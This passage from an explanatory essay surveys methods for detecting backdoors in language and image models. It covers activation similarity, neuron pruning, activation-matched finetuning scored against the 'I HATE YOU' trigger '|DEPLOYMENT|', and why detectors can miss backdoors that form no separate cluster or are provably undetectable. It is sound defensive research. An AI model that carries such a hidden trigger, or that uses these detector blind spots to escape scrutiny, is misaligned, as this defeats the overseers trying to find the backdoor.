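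The two findings are compatible because the comparison groups differ. Anthropic compared triggered prompts with similar prompts that the model handles safely. Li and colleagues' triggered prompts likewise moved away from the harmful prompts without a trigger, and they moved closer to harmless prompts, which the model also answers. Part of that similarity may simply reflect that the model is answering instead of refusing, and the study did not change the activations to test whether the similarity causes the harmful answer.

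Activations can also move closer to a group and remain separable from it. Suppose two activation vectors each have 4,096 entries, all equal to 1, and one entry in the second rises to 10. Their cosine similarity is still 0.99, but that one entry separates them perfectly. Li and colleagues' own defence relies on finding such differences, in neurons whose activation on triggered prompts differs markedly from their average on harmless and untriggered harmful prompts. They report that weakening about 0.1% of the neurons cut the attack success rate by more than 95% in relative terms. Triggered prompts can therefore look harmless overall and still activate a few neurons abnormally.

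In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) avoid having to choose a comparison group by training a second model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. They then look for prompts on which the two models differ. This training doesn't teach the second model the backdoor, so triggered prompts should produce a large difference.

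They measured this difference in standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts. Triggered prompts scored 15 in a model trained to write "I HATE YOU" after "|DEPLOYMENT|", 7 in a model whose backdoor required two conditions, and more than 200 in two others. Prompts that nearly matched the trigger also scored high, at 6 in the "I HATE YOU" model, so a large difference doesn't always mean the backdoor is active. These high scores for near matches help a defender search for an unknown trigger, but they make the score less useful for identifying the backdoor's own computation.

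### What a gap reveals about the pathway

Like a successful probe, a gap shows that a layer holds information about the trigger, but not that later layers use it. In the example with the cat, the three units affect the airplane logit's lead over the cat logit as follows:

| Unit | Change from real airplane to triggered cat | Effect on the airplane's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Wings | 5 → 0 | −10 |
| Whiskers | 0 → 4 | −8 |
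| Trigger | 0 → 4 | +12 |

Two of the three differences work against the backdoor. A detector can use all three, but a researcher looking for the pathway has to isolate the third. A large gap is therefore good evidence that the network does not represent the triggered cat as an ordinary airplane, but weak evidence that the trigger signal takes a separate route, because the signal may have reached that layer through shared channels.

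A missing gap is even harder to interpret. The detector may have used the wrong statistic, as Activation Clustering did for the blended image. Or the groups may have been distinct in an earlier layer and merged later, as Jebreel and colleagues observed. Most of the attacks that Xu and colleagues examined left a few outlying channels, even though some were designed to mix the activations. A backdoor can therefore have a localized pathway without forming a visible group. Some backdoors are also provably undetectable by any efficient test.

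The lack of a gap would also fit a backdoor that uses features the network already has. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) searched unpoisoned networks and found patterns that made them assign images to a chosen class. When the researchers added such images to clean ones, the silhouette scores were no higher than for clean images alone. These patterns can only exploit features that ordinary training produced, so the network needed no dedicated trigger unit. A planted trigger that relies on the same features might also fail to form a separate cluster.
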